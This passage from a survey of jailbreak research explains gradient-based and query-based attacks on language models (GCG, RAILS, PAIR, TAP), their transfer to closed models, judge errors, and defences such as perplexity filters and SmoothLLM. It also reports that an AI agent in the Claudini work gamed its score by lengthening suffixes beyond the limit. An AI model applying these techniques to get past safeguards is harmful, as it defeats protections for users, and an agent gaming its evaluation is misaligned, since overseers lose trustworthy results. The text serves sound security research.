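GCG can easily combine gradients from several models only if they split text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of surrogates. RAILS, a search method by Nurlanov and colleagues, does not use gradients. It swaps tokens at random, passes the resulting text to several open models and keeps the version with the lowest combined loss. RAILS needs only the models' numerical outputs, so each model can split the text in its own way.

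With surrogates from different families, RAILS succeeded on 82.9% of goals on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo and 51.2% on Gemini Pro. GCG succeeded on 53.5%, 19.5% and 12.5%. RAILS could try up to 20 prompts per goal on the target, so extra attempts may explain part of its lead. The variety of surrogates also mattered, since adding Llama 3 raised success on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0%. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than longer ones, although longer ones worked best on the surrogate.

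In a direct attack on Llama-2, with the same computation and one attempt per goal, the basic RAILS search succeeded 42% of the time and GCG 45%. The attacker therefore needed a similar model to query without limit, but didn't need its gradients.

*Claudini* (2026) automated the design of the search. Its developers gave AI agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack methods, their results and a program that scored new methods using a fixed amount of computing. The agents wrote a variant, ran it, read the score and tried again. Their best variant against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open detector from OpenAI, got 80% of 40 harmful test requests past it, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

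The agent developed other variants while trying to make three small models output random strings of tokens. One of these variants then succeeded in all 50 prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best earlier method reached 82% after automatic tuning.

Only the algorithm carried over in that test, and each attack still computed gradients on Meta-SecAlign's own weights, so the result does not show that the suffixes would work on a closed model. Most of the gains came from recombining and tuning older methods, and the agent did much worse without the library of published attacks. Late in one run, it began gaming the score, for instance by lengthening the suffix beyond the limit. Closed systems face a more immediate danger when a company uses an openly available detector, because an attacker can download the detector and use its gradients to attack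 it, even if the main model stays secret.

### What withheld weights protect

Transfer to newer closed models varies widely. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a gradient-based attack called DSN succeeded in a single attempt 88% of the time on GPT-3.5, 11% on GPT-4o and 1.67% on Claude Sonnet 4. *JailBound* (2026) optimised prompts on an open model with 14 billion parameters and reported average transfer rates of 17.5% to Claude Opus 4.5, 32.9% to GPT-5.1 and 47.5% to Gemini 3 Pro.

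Attack images have transferred less well. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) optimised them on a small open model. With an attack image, GPT-5 complied with 26% of harmful requests, up from 24% without any attack, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with 20%, down from 30%. The researchers blamed the large difference in size between the surrogate and the targets, but lacked the computing power to test a larger surrogate.

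Low transfer does not prove that secrecy protects a closed model. Anyone can download Llama-2, yet none of the GCG prompts that Chao and colleagues transferred from Vicuna worked on it. Its safety training or its differences from Vicuna stopped them. Measuring what secrecy adds would require comparing transferred attacks with gradient attacks on the closed model itself, which normally only its developer can do.

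Keeping a model's weights secret prevents attackers from optimising directly on it, so they have to guess which surrogate is close enough. The company cannot control how good those guesses are. Other developers may release similar models, and Tan and colleagues showed that if the company built its model from a public one, that public model makes an especially good surrogate. The replies from the company's model can also help attackers.

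Angell and colleagues trained open models on a target's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions, together with the open models' own refusals of harmful ones. In all three pairs, the trained model became more similar to the target, and jailbreaks developed on it transferred better. Because the queries to the target were harmless, they contained nothing for a jailbreak filter to detect. The targets were open models with at most 27 billion parameters, and a small surrogate may not imitate a much larger system as well. The researchers concluded that developers should add classifiers outside the model, which they can update without changing the model itself.

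Defenders can use transfer as well. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) sent each prompt to several very small models before the main one and gave their draft replies to a detector. If a jailbreak transferred to a small model, the detector could catch it from the harmful draft. This reduced the rate of missed jailbreaks from GCG and AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts) by 32.4% on average compared with a detector that read only the prompt, though the benefit varied greatly between tests. The share of harmless prompts handled correctly stayed at 98%.

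## PAIR: a language model that rewrites prompts after each refusal

Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), which Chao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a second language model to automate what people do when they jailbreak chatbots by hand. People wrap the request in a story or a pretext, read the refusal and try another wording. This takes no gradients or scores, but it takes time and imagination. They write in ordinary language, whereas GCG produces strings that look like gibberish and needs hundreds of thousands of runs on a model the attacker controls. PAIR sends its prompts directly to the target and needs only text feedback, so it doesn't need a surrogate.

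### Attacker, target and judge

PAIR uses three models: the target, an attacker model that writes prompts for it, and a judge that reads each prompt together with the target's reply. The person running PAIR describes the goal in words, and the program then runs without further input from them.

Chao and colleagues state the task as a search problem. The attacker has to

find a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1,

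where R is the reply that the target draws from its token probabilities. JUDGE equals 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. PAIR never sees the probabilities and can only collect samples by asking. It has no loss to lower, as GCG does, so it relies on a language model to read each failed reply and work out what to change.

Because R is a random draw, the same prompt can work once and fail the next time. Chao and colleagues removed most of this randomness from their experiments by having the target always pick its most probable token.

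The search repeats four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target replies to it.
3. The judge scores the prompt and reply.
4. If the judge finds a jailbreak, PAIR returns the prompt and stops. Otherwise it adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the attacker model's conversation and goes back to step 1.

The score comes from the attacker's own judge, so the target still gives away nothing but text.

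The attacker model follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions given before the conversation starts. These state the goal, suggest kinds of persuasion and give examples. In each round, the model first writes a short note, which Chao and colleagues call the improvement, on what the last reply suggests and what to change. The model writes the new prompt after this note, so the note can shape it.

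Only the attacker model's context includes earlier rounds. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so it cannot detect that a prompt rewords an earlier request. If the conversation exceeds the attacker model's context window, PAIR drops the oldest rounds.

Chao and colleagues chose Vicuna as the attacker model for their first experiments. They rejected Llama 2 because it often refused even harmless requests. Because Vicuna is an open model, they could also write the start of each output themselves, which kept the model to the required format. GPT-3.5 scored higher than Vicuna on standard tests of ability but was a worse attacker. It jailbroke PaLM-2 on 58% of goals, compared with 72% for Vicuna. The researchers suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back.

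### Three rounds with a toy assistant

For example, a developer might forbid an assistant to say the word “blue”. The judge would then score a reply 10 if it contains the word, 1 if it is a flat refusal, and something in between if the assistant partly complies.

In the first round, the attacker model asks what colour a clear sky is at noon. The assistant replies that it can't name that colour, and the judge gives a score of 1. The question did not contain the banned word, so the assistant must have worked out the answer and recognised it as forbidden. Disguising words in the question would probably not help.

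Next, the attacker model asks for the colours of the rainbow in order, since the assistant might include the word in a routine list. The assistant names six colours and says it has left one out. The judge scores this 4. The assistant is evidently willing to discuss colours but withholds one name. The attacker model might note that the assistant checks for the word whenever it names a colour, so the next prompt should ask for the word as something other than a colour.

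In the third round, it asks which animal is the largest that has ever lived. The assistant names the blue whale, the judge scores the reply 10, and PAIR returns the question as its result.

An attacker with only decision feedback would have seen "blocked" twice and had no reason to switch from colours to animals. The written replies made the switch look sensible, but did not guarantee it would work. The attacker model's interpretation of a refusal has no known margin of error, unlike a finite-difference estimate. The target's stated reason for refusing may also have little to do with the actual cause.

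### Many short conversations

A single conversation can get stuck on a bad idea. PAIR therefore runs N separate conversations, called streams, each for at most K rounds, and stops when any of them succeeds. The streams can run at the same time and do not share their histories. The target receives at most N × K queries per goal.

With a fixed number of queries, running more streams means fewer rounds in each. In the final version of their paper, from 2024, Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of three rounds each, which allows up to 90 queries. A single stream of 90 rounds would allow the same number, but the attacker model would get only one fresh start.

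### Results on seven models

The main experiment used the 100 goals of JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote the prompts. The first version of the paper, from 2023, had used different goals, a different attacker model, a different judge and at most 60 queries:

| Target | First version, 50 goals | Final version, 100 goals |
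|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini Pro | not tested | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 48% |
| PaLM-2 | 72% | not in this comparison |
| Llama 2 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude 2 | 6% | 0% |

The rates fell between versions even though PAIR had 50% more queries. Because so much else changed, the drop cannot be attributed to any one cause, but it gives an idea of how much a success rate depends on the test.

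The order of the targets hardly changed, and it has little to do with whether their weights are secret. Vicuna and Llama 2 are both open models, yet PAIR broke Vicuna on most goals and Llama 2 on very few. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are both closed, and PAIR succeeded on about half the goals against GPT-4 and none against Claude 2. Chao and colleagues credit Llama 2's resistance to its extensive safety training. Hiding the weights cannot affect the result of an attack that never uses them, so such an attack tests safety training fairly directly.

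In the first version, PAIR took about five minutes per goal on average, compared with about 150 minutes for GCG on the same kind of graphics processor.

### What a jailbreak costs in queries

In the final results, PAIR averaged between 10 and 56 queries per success, depending on the target, so the "twenty queries" in the paper's title describes the easier targets better than the harder ones. These averages exclude every goal on which PAIR failed.

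The omission makes a large difference. On GPT-4, PAIR failed on 52 goals and used all 90 queries on each, a total of 4,680. Spread over the 48 successes, the failures alone add about 98 queries per jailbreak. Someone with a single goal does not know beforehand whether PAIR will fail on it, and has to be ready to use all 90 queries.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) noticed the same thing in *Tree of Attacks* when they ran PAIR with a limit of 60 queries. They averaged over all goals, including failures, and got 39.6 queries on GPT-4, while the first version of Chao and colleagues' paper had reported 16.6. Including failures accounts for most of the gap, since the average is 33 if 62% of goals take 16.6 queries and the other 38% take 60.

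Even the larger figures are far smaller than those for GCG and for label-only attacks on image classifiers. The library reader allowed fifty messages a day could complete a full PAIR run in two days.

### How much refinement contributes

The name of the method and its description both put refinement at the centre. The attacker model reads a refusal, works out what went wrong and improves the prompt. A high success rate does not prove that this is what happens. Suppose that refinement did nothing and that every prompt, first or third, had an independent 2% chance of working. The chance that at least one of 90 prompts works would still be

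1 − 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 84%.

Attacks that drop feedback altogether and simply try many variants exploit exactly this arithmetic.

The default settings allow limited refinement. Of the 90 queries in a full run, 30 are opening prompts that the attacker model writes before seeing any reply. Another 30 follow one refusal, and the last 30 follow two. Chao and colleagues chose these settings after running conversations with GPT-3.5 for up to eight rounds on thirty goals. PAIR was most likely to find a jailbreak with its first or second prompt, and later rounds helped less and less. Beyond about fifty rounds the results got worse, apparently because the attacker model began repeating itself.

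Two rounds per conversation were the most efficient in that experiment, which is some evidence that refinement helps. A conversation reaches its second round only if the first prompt failed, so second prompts are tried on harder cases on average. If they still succeed about as often as first prompts, seeing the refusal probably helped the attacking model write a better prompt.

Better evidence comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its effect. Chao and colleagues removed the improvement note, so that the attacker model wrote each new prompt without first analysing the last reply. Success on PaLM-2 fell from 72% to 56%. The drop must have come from later rounds, because the note is empty in the first. Removing the examples from the attacker model's instructions lowered success only to 70%, but it raised the average number of queries from 14.6 to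 21.3 and made the prompts more direct and less inventive.

The drop from 72% to 56% is a difference of eight goals out of 50. In the final version, the same default setup scored 93% in the ablation of the attacker's instructions and 88% in the main results, so differences of a few points mean little. The cleanest test would use all 90 queries on opening prompts and compare the result with 30 streams of three. Without that test, the evidence suggests that revising a prompt once or twice after a refusal helps, that a longer exchange adds little, and that much of PAIR's success comes from starting new streams.

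However, Mehrotra and colleagues found that many opening prompts in PAIR's streams followed nearly identical strategies, because every stream began with the same instructions. The final version of PAIR may reduce this overlap because it fills a template with different strategies, including an appeal to logic.

### The judge's mistakes

The judge decides when to stop the search and which goals count as successes. In the first version, GPT-4 graded each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a jailbreak. The final version used Llama Guard, an open detector from Meta that labels a conversation safe or unsafe. When Chao and colleagues compared its labels with those of human annotators, it agreed with them 76% of the time, counted 7% of failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 47% of real jailbreaks.

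When the judge misses a jailbreak, PAIR keeps searching and may find another that the judge recognises, in which case the mistake only adds some queries. If it doesn't, the goal is counted as a failure even though a person would have called it a success.

False positives inflate PAIR's measured success rate, and a search gives them many chances to occur. If each failed reply had an independent 7% chance of passing as a jailbreak, a run of 90 failures would produce at least one false success more than 99% of the time. But Claude 2 yielded no successes in 9,000 replies across 100 goals, so the judge evidently almost never labels a flat refusal as a jailbreak. Its false positives must come mainly from ambiguous replies, such as a story that mentions the forbidden subject without giving any usable detail. PAIR's measured rate is therefore likely to be more accurate for targets that refuse bluntly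 than for those that partly comply.

### TAP: branching and pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues built Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) on PAIR after observing that most prompts from PAIR's attacker model were no longer requests for what the attacker wanted. One such prompt made the next more likely to stray, because the attacker model's input includes its earlier attempts.

TAP arranges the attempts as a tree and grows it one layer at a time:

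1. For each prompt it has kept, the attacker model writes four variations.
2. An evaluator, another language model, discards any variation that no longer asks for the original information.
3. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator scores the replies. If one is a jailbreak, TAP stops.
4. Otherwise TAP keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, each with its own conversation history, and starts the next layer.

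In the toy example, the attacker model might turn its question about the sky into four others. One might ask for the colours of the rainbow, another for the largest animal, and a third for the legends people tell about rainbows. The evaluator would discard the third before it reached the assistant, because an honest answer need not contain the word “blue”. This check uses a query to the attacker's own evaluator but saves one to the target, whose provider counts queries and may monitor them.

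A tree of ten layers could send up to 400 queries, but pruning keeps the actual number far lower. TAP averaged 66 queries on Llama 2, where it nearly always failed and had no early successes to shorten its runs. With GPT-4 as evaluator, an attack on one of the commercial models cost less than $3 per goal.

PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per prompt and no pruning. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two on 50 goals, with Vicuna as attacker model and GPT-4 as evaluator in both. The query figures are averages over all goals, including failures:

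| Target | PAIR success | PAIR queries | TAP success | TAP queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |
| Llama 2 | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |

TAP sent more than twice as many queries as PAIR to Claude 3 Opus, but it succeeded more than twice as often. TAP needed about 194 queries per jailbreak, and PAIR needed about 229.

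TAP's lead over PAIR shrinks when people do the grading. Mehrotra and colleagues read the replies without knowing which method had produced them, and found that TAP succeeded 74% of the time on GPT-4 and 76% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 60% and 58% for PAIR. When GPT-4 graded the replies, TAP led by 30 and 40 points on the same two models. The researchers report that GPT-4 missed no real jailbreaks as a judge, but it counted fewer successes for PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo than they did, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

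The researchers tested each of the two additions by removing it from TAP and attacking GPT-4 Turbo. Without the check for off-topic prompts, TAP succeeded on 72% of goals instead of 84% and sent more than twice as many queries. Without branching, success fell to 48%, close to PAIR's 44%, even though the researchers repeated the single-chain version up to 40 times per goal. Most of the gain in success therefore came from branching, where the attacker model tries several continuations of the same history.

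The evaluator's scores seem to matter much less. When Mehrotra and colleagues had the evaluator answer yes or no instead of grading from 1 to 10, TAP succeeded on 86% of goals, slightly more than before. With yes-or-no scores, every prompt left at the end of a layer has the same failing score, so TAP chooses which ten to keep arbitrarily. This did no harm, which suggests that the attacker model gets its useful information from the wording of the replies.

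Neither PAIR nor TAP works well unless the evaluator can recognise a successful jailbreak. With GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 84% to 4%. GPT-3.5 often wrongly labelled responses as jailbreaks, so TAP stopped after an average of 4.4 queries. A simple check for phrases such as “I'm sorry” did equally badly for the same reason.

Prompts from both methods also transferred between models. Of the 45 TAP prompts that had jailbroken GPT-4, 29 worked on GPT-4 Turbo and 5 on Claude 3 Opus. For PAIR, the figures were 19 and 7 out of 30. None of 50 GCG suffixes optimized on Vicuna worked on either model. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR may succeed only on goals that are easy on every model, in which case its prompts would transfer well whatever their quality.

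### Tests on models of 2025 and 2026

PAIR remains a standard tool. *OpenRT* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against attacks, includes it and uses GPT-5.1 as the target in its example. Recent tests of PAIR have often used small or older models, which makes it harder to tell how well the method still works.

The most informative comparison for TAP comes from *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, which gave it 80 queries for each of the 100 JailbreakBench goals. For comparison, the study also sent each request without any disguise up to 80 times and counted the goal as a success if any reply complied:

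| Target | TAP | Plain request, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 75% | 98% |
| Llama 2 | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 3 | 33% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17% | 9% |

On Vicuna, rewriting the prompt worked less well than repeating the plain request. Vicuna often complies with a plain request after enough attempts, and disguising the request may produce a reply that no longer matches the goal. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded more than three times as often as repetition. On Claude Sonnet 4, TAP achieved 17 of 100 goals, eight more than repetition, though chance could account for some of that lead. Without repetition as a baseline, TAP would have received credit for all 17.

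A query-only attacker could do better than either column shows. In the same study, a published attack that hides requests inside fixed templates, without reading replies or refining anything, succeeded on 98% of goals on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4, with only 36 queries per goal. By 2025, a good template could beat an attacker model that devises its own ways to hide requests.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* measured a 36% success rate for TAP on GPT-4o, down from the 94% that Mehrotra and colleagues had measured. On Llama 2, whose weights have not changed, the rate rose from 4% to 34%. No single correction would reconcile both pairs of figures. The two studies used different goals and judges, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* let the targets pick tokens at random, while Mehrotra and colleagues had them choose the most probable token when possible.

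In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the goals, the attacker's resources and the definition of success. Two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are comparable and the judges measure them accurately. They liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. The columns of the table above meet the first condition because both attacks had the same goals, budget and judge, but a comparison between TAP in 2023 and TAP in 2026 does not meet it.

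Even the ranking of PAIR and TAP is unstable. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on US criminal law, found that PAIR clearly outperformed TAP on two small open models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Gemma-2B, TAP barely improved on the baseline in most categories of crime, while PAIR drew highly harmful replies in every category.

Differences in setup could produce such a reversal. In *SoK*, a 2026 survey of prompt security, Hong, Wu and colleagues tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that success varied with the language model that assisted the attacker. When they rejudged identical replies, the verdict also depended on how they described the forbidden behaviour to the judge. That matters a great deal for PAIR and TAP, because both reword the request.

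The target's system prompt can also affect PAIR's success rate. Park and colleagues used PAIR and two other attacks to develop prompts against seven open models in their default state, then replayed the prompts after giving each model a personality, such as conscientious or extraverted, through its system prompt. In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the success rate, although none of the personality instructions concerned safety. Plain harmful requests failed both in the default state and with every personality. Companies routinely use system prompts to give models a role, so a success rate measured on the bare model may not apply to the product. The replayed prompts were fixed, whereas a live PAIR run could also adapt to the personality.

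*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports only that its attacks on the strongest closed models had success rates near zero in pilot runs. It attributes this to the providers' extensive internal safeguards, whose effects an outsider cannot separate from those of the model's own training. Its main tests also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that newer models can do before they answer, so the figure for Claude Sonnet 4 may not apply to the model as people use it.

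*ADVERSA* (2026) tested a method related to PAIR on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. An attacker model held five conversations of up to ten rounds with each. Unlike in PAIR, the conversation carried over from round to round. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, two with Claude Opus 4.6 and one with each of the others. The sample is too small to rank the models, but it shows that a few attempts in plain language could still succeed against leading systems in early 2026.

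The successes came early, which matches what Chao and colleagues found on GPT-3.5. Three came in the first round, before the attacker model had seen any reply, and the fourth came in the second round, after the attacker had changed its approach. The other 11 conversations ran for all ten rounds without success. In those with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker model refused three times to write an attack, so some of that target's apparent resistance was due to the attacker's refusals.

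## Perplexity filters and SmoothLLM: defences designed for gradient-found strings

PAIR's prompts read like ordinary requests, while GCG's suffixes look like gibberish. Within months of GCG's publication in 2023, researchers proposed defences that exploit this difference. Perplexity filters block text that is too odd for a person to have written. GCG's search also tends to produce suffixes that stop working when a few characters change, and SmoothLLM relies on this fragility. Neither defence has to recognise a harmful request from its meaning.

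### Measuring how odd a text is

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, computed it with GPT-2, an old and small open model, using the formula

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ],

where t is the number of tokens. Multiplying the token probabilities together, taking the t-th root and inverting it gives the same number.

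Suppose a model gives the four words of "the butler did it" the probabilities 0.05, 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5. Their product is 0.00005, so the perplexity is (1/0.00005)^(1/4), or about 12. On average, the model was as unsure of each word as if it had to pick from 12 equally likely words. If someone scrambles the sentence into "it butler the did", the probabilities might be 0.01, 0.0001, 0.002 and 0.005, which gives a perplexity of about 562. A filter with a threshold of 200 would pass the first sentence and block the second.

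Because perplexity is an average, a long fluent request can hide a garbled suffix. A 20-token request with a perplexity of 20, followed by a 20-token suffix with a perplexity of 8,100, scores about 400. If the request is 100 tokens long, the score falls to about 54. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also tested a windowed filter, which scores the prompt in chunks of ten tokens and flags it if any chunk's perplexity is too high. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a later refinement that checks each token individually, taking its context into account.

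### Where to put the threshold

Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter lets all of these through and leaves the model's safety training to refuse them. On each of five open models, the windowed filter blocked every GCG prompt and the plain filter blocked at least 99%.

The filters also blocked harmless messages. Each model computed the perplexities for its own filter. Averaged across models, the plain filter stopped 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter stopped 8.9%. With Guanaco, the windowed filter stopped 16%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to drop about one harmless query in ten, and suggested sending flagged prompts to further checks instead of rejecting them.

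Alon and Kamfonas compared 1,407 strings from GCG with about 175,000 ordinary prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the real attack candidates scored above 200. A threshold of 1,000 would miss roughly a tenth of the strings, and a lower one would block more ordinary prompts. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. High scores were common for very short prompts, especially those containing code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

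A single typo can be enough to make a perplexity filter reject a harmless sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". *ArtPrompt* (2024) applied the AdvBench rule with GPT-2 and got a threshold of 175.57. A filter with that threshold would accept the first sentence and reject the other two.

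Alon and Kamfonas reduced such mistakes by also using prompt length. GCG prompts are long because the suffix follows a complete request, whereas many of the ordinary prompts with huge perplexities were only a few words long. A small classifier trained on perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 GCG strings in the test set. The F2 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, giving more weight to the first. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for a perplexity threshold of 1,000.

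### SmoothLLM: a vote among altered copies

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that changing a small percentage of the characters in a GCG suffix often cut its success rate by more than a factor of ten. Their defence makes such changes to every incoming prompt:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, replace a random q% of the characters with random ones.
3. Send every copy to the model, and have a judge decide whether each reply is a jailbreak.
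4. Take a majority vote, and return a randomly chosen reply that agrees with it.

SmoothLLM's changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, because it has no information about whether the prompt contains a suffix or where one begins. Other versions insert characters or overwrite a run of consecutive characters. The user sees only one reply, not the votes. If most of the replies are jailbreaks, SmoothLLM returns a jailbreak.

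Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of goals on Vicuna and about half on Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt with randomly replaced characters. With only two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the rates were 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2.

The changes also make harmless prompts harder to read. With 20 copies and only 5% of characters altered, accuracy on PIQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. With many more characters altered, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words and symbols. Several common judges count that reply as a jailbreak, so altering more characters sometimes raised the measured attack success rate.

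### What the guarantee assumes

SmoothLLM comes with a mathematical guarantee, which depends on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if it fails whenever k or more of its characters have changed, and works otherwise. Take a prompt of m characters, of which s belong to the suffix, and alter M characters at random. The chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model is then

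α = Σ C(s, i) × C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), summed over every i from k upwards,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The full formula also makes a small correction for random replacements that happen to match the original character. The defence holds if at least half of the N copies fail, which for an even N has probability

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 to N.

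The GCG prompts for Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, including a 95-character suffix. Altering 10% of a prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix on average. If the suffix breaks after eight changes (k = 8) and replacements come from an alphabet of 100 characters, one altered copy would stop the attack about 78% of the time (α ≈ 0.78), and a vote among ten copies would stop it 99% of the time.

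The result is very sensitive to k, which the defender does not know. If SmoothLLM altered only 5% of the characters, it would change eight, and all eight would have to land in the suffix to stop the attack. The chance of that is below 1%, so most copies would still produce a jailbreak and the vote would almost always return one. The guarantee also covers only a single submission. SmoothLLM draws new random changes each time, so an attacker who sent the same prompt to the 99% defence 100 times would have about a 65% chance of getting through at least once.

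Real suffixes do not break at a fixed number of changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured how often GCG and PAIR prompts still worked on Llama 2 and Vicuna as they altered more characters. Success declined gradually and did not drop to zero. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve

success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

which falls below 5% only after six changes and never below 1.3%. They replaced the original assumption with a weaker one, in which an attack still succeeds with probability up to ε after k or more changes. Setting ε to 5% in the example above multiplies α by 0.95 and lowers the guarantee from 99.0% to 97.7%. That is a small loss, but ε comes from measurements on known attacks, and a different attack or model may have a different value. *DoubtProbe* has a similar reservation about SmoothLLM, that its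 signal may stay sensitive to the target model and to assumptions about the perturbations.

### GCG and PAIR against both defences

Chao and colleagues tested their own attack, PAIR, against both defences and compared it with GCG. All four developers of SmoothLLM were on the team. They used ten copies with 10% of characters altered, and set the perplexity threshold at the highest value among the plain JailbreakBench requests:

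| Attack and target | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG on Vicuna | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GCG on GPT-3.5 (transferred from Vicuna) | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| PAIR on Vicuna | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| PAIR on GPT-3.5 | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| PAIR on GPT-4 | 48% | 25% | 40% |

Both defences stopped nearly all GCG attacks. Against PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4, the perplexity filter had little effect, and SmoothLLM cut the success rate by about half. PAIR on Llama 2 and GCG transferred to GPT-4 succeeded at most 4% of the time even without a defence, so those results are of little use for judging the defences.

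PAIR gets past a perplexity filter because a language model writes its prompts, and text from one language model is usually easy for another to predict. People write predictable text too. The classifier that caught nearly all of Alon and Kamfonas's GCG strings missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set.

SmoothLLM has trouble with PAIR because a sentence can keep its meaning despite a few wrong characters. In the toy example with the forbidden word "blue", PAIR succeeded by asking which animal is the largest that has ever lived. Altering about 10% of the characters might give "Whizh animal is the lar%est thft has ever liv3d?", and most models would still name the blue whale. A GCG suffix works through a particular sequence of tokens rather than through meaning, and one wrong character can change several of those tokens. SmoothLLM's guarantee also does not cover PAIR, because PAIR's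 prompts contain no separate suffix that could break after k changes.

The drop on GPT-3.5 is harder to explain. A perplexity filter examines only the prompt, so the prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 may have had higher perplexity than those that worked on Vicuna. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM had an even larger effect on GPT-3.5, a reduction by a factor of 29 instead of about five.

In all these tests, Chao and colleagues found each prompt on an undefended model and then replayed it against the defence, so PAIR received no replies from the defended system. If PAIR were run directly against that system, it could rewrite prompts that the defence had stopped, and its success rates might be higher.

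Rewriting the whole prompt is a more natural way to disrupt a fluent attack than changing characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces its random character changes with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning. Jain and colleagues had already tested having ChatGPT paraphrase each prompt once. This cut GCG's success on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no suffix, but lowered the quality of answers to harmless requests by about 10%.

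### The case for cheap filters

Supporters of these defences can point out that GCG was a real and largely automatic attack, and that a filter that needs only one pass through a small model stopped it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) found that perplexities from a model with about a billion parameters separated GCG-made strings almost perfectly from real user messages. A company can add either defence without retraining its model. Even if a filter only forces attackers to switch from GCG to PAIR, it removes one of their options.

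Jain and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the filter. They added perplexity to the quantity that GCG tries to lower:

L = (1 − w) × L_jailbreak + w × L_perplexity.

With w at 0.1, nearly all prompts got past the plain filter but only about 20% got past the windowed one, and the suffixes were hardly more effective than no suffix. An attacker can change an image in so many ways that it is usually easy to evade a detector and still fool the model. Doing both was harder with the text-search methods of 2023, and the researchers argued that defences too weak for images might still be useful for text. Suffixes of ten tokens instead of 20 succeeded more often and got past the windowed filter 32% of the time instead of 17%.

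They also argued that evaluators should usually assume that attackers cannot access the filter's weights, since companies keep these secret. But this assumption does not hold for a filter built on a public model such as GPT-2, where only the threshold is secret.

Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM is efficient because it usually needs at most 20 model calls per prompt, while GCG needs about 256,000 to find a suffix. This comparison makes the defence look more efficient than it is, because the company has to run the extra calls on every message, including harmless ones, while an attacker who finds a universal suffix can reuse it.

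### Results from 2025 and 2026

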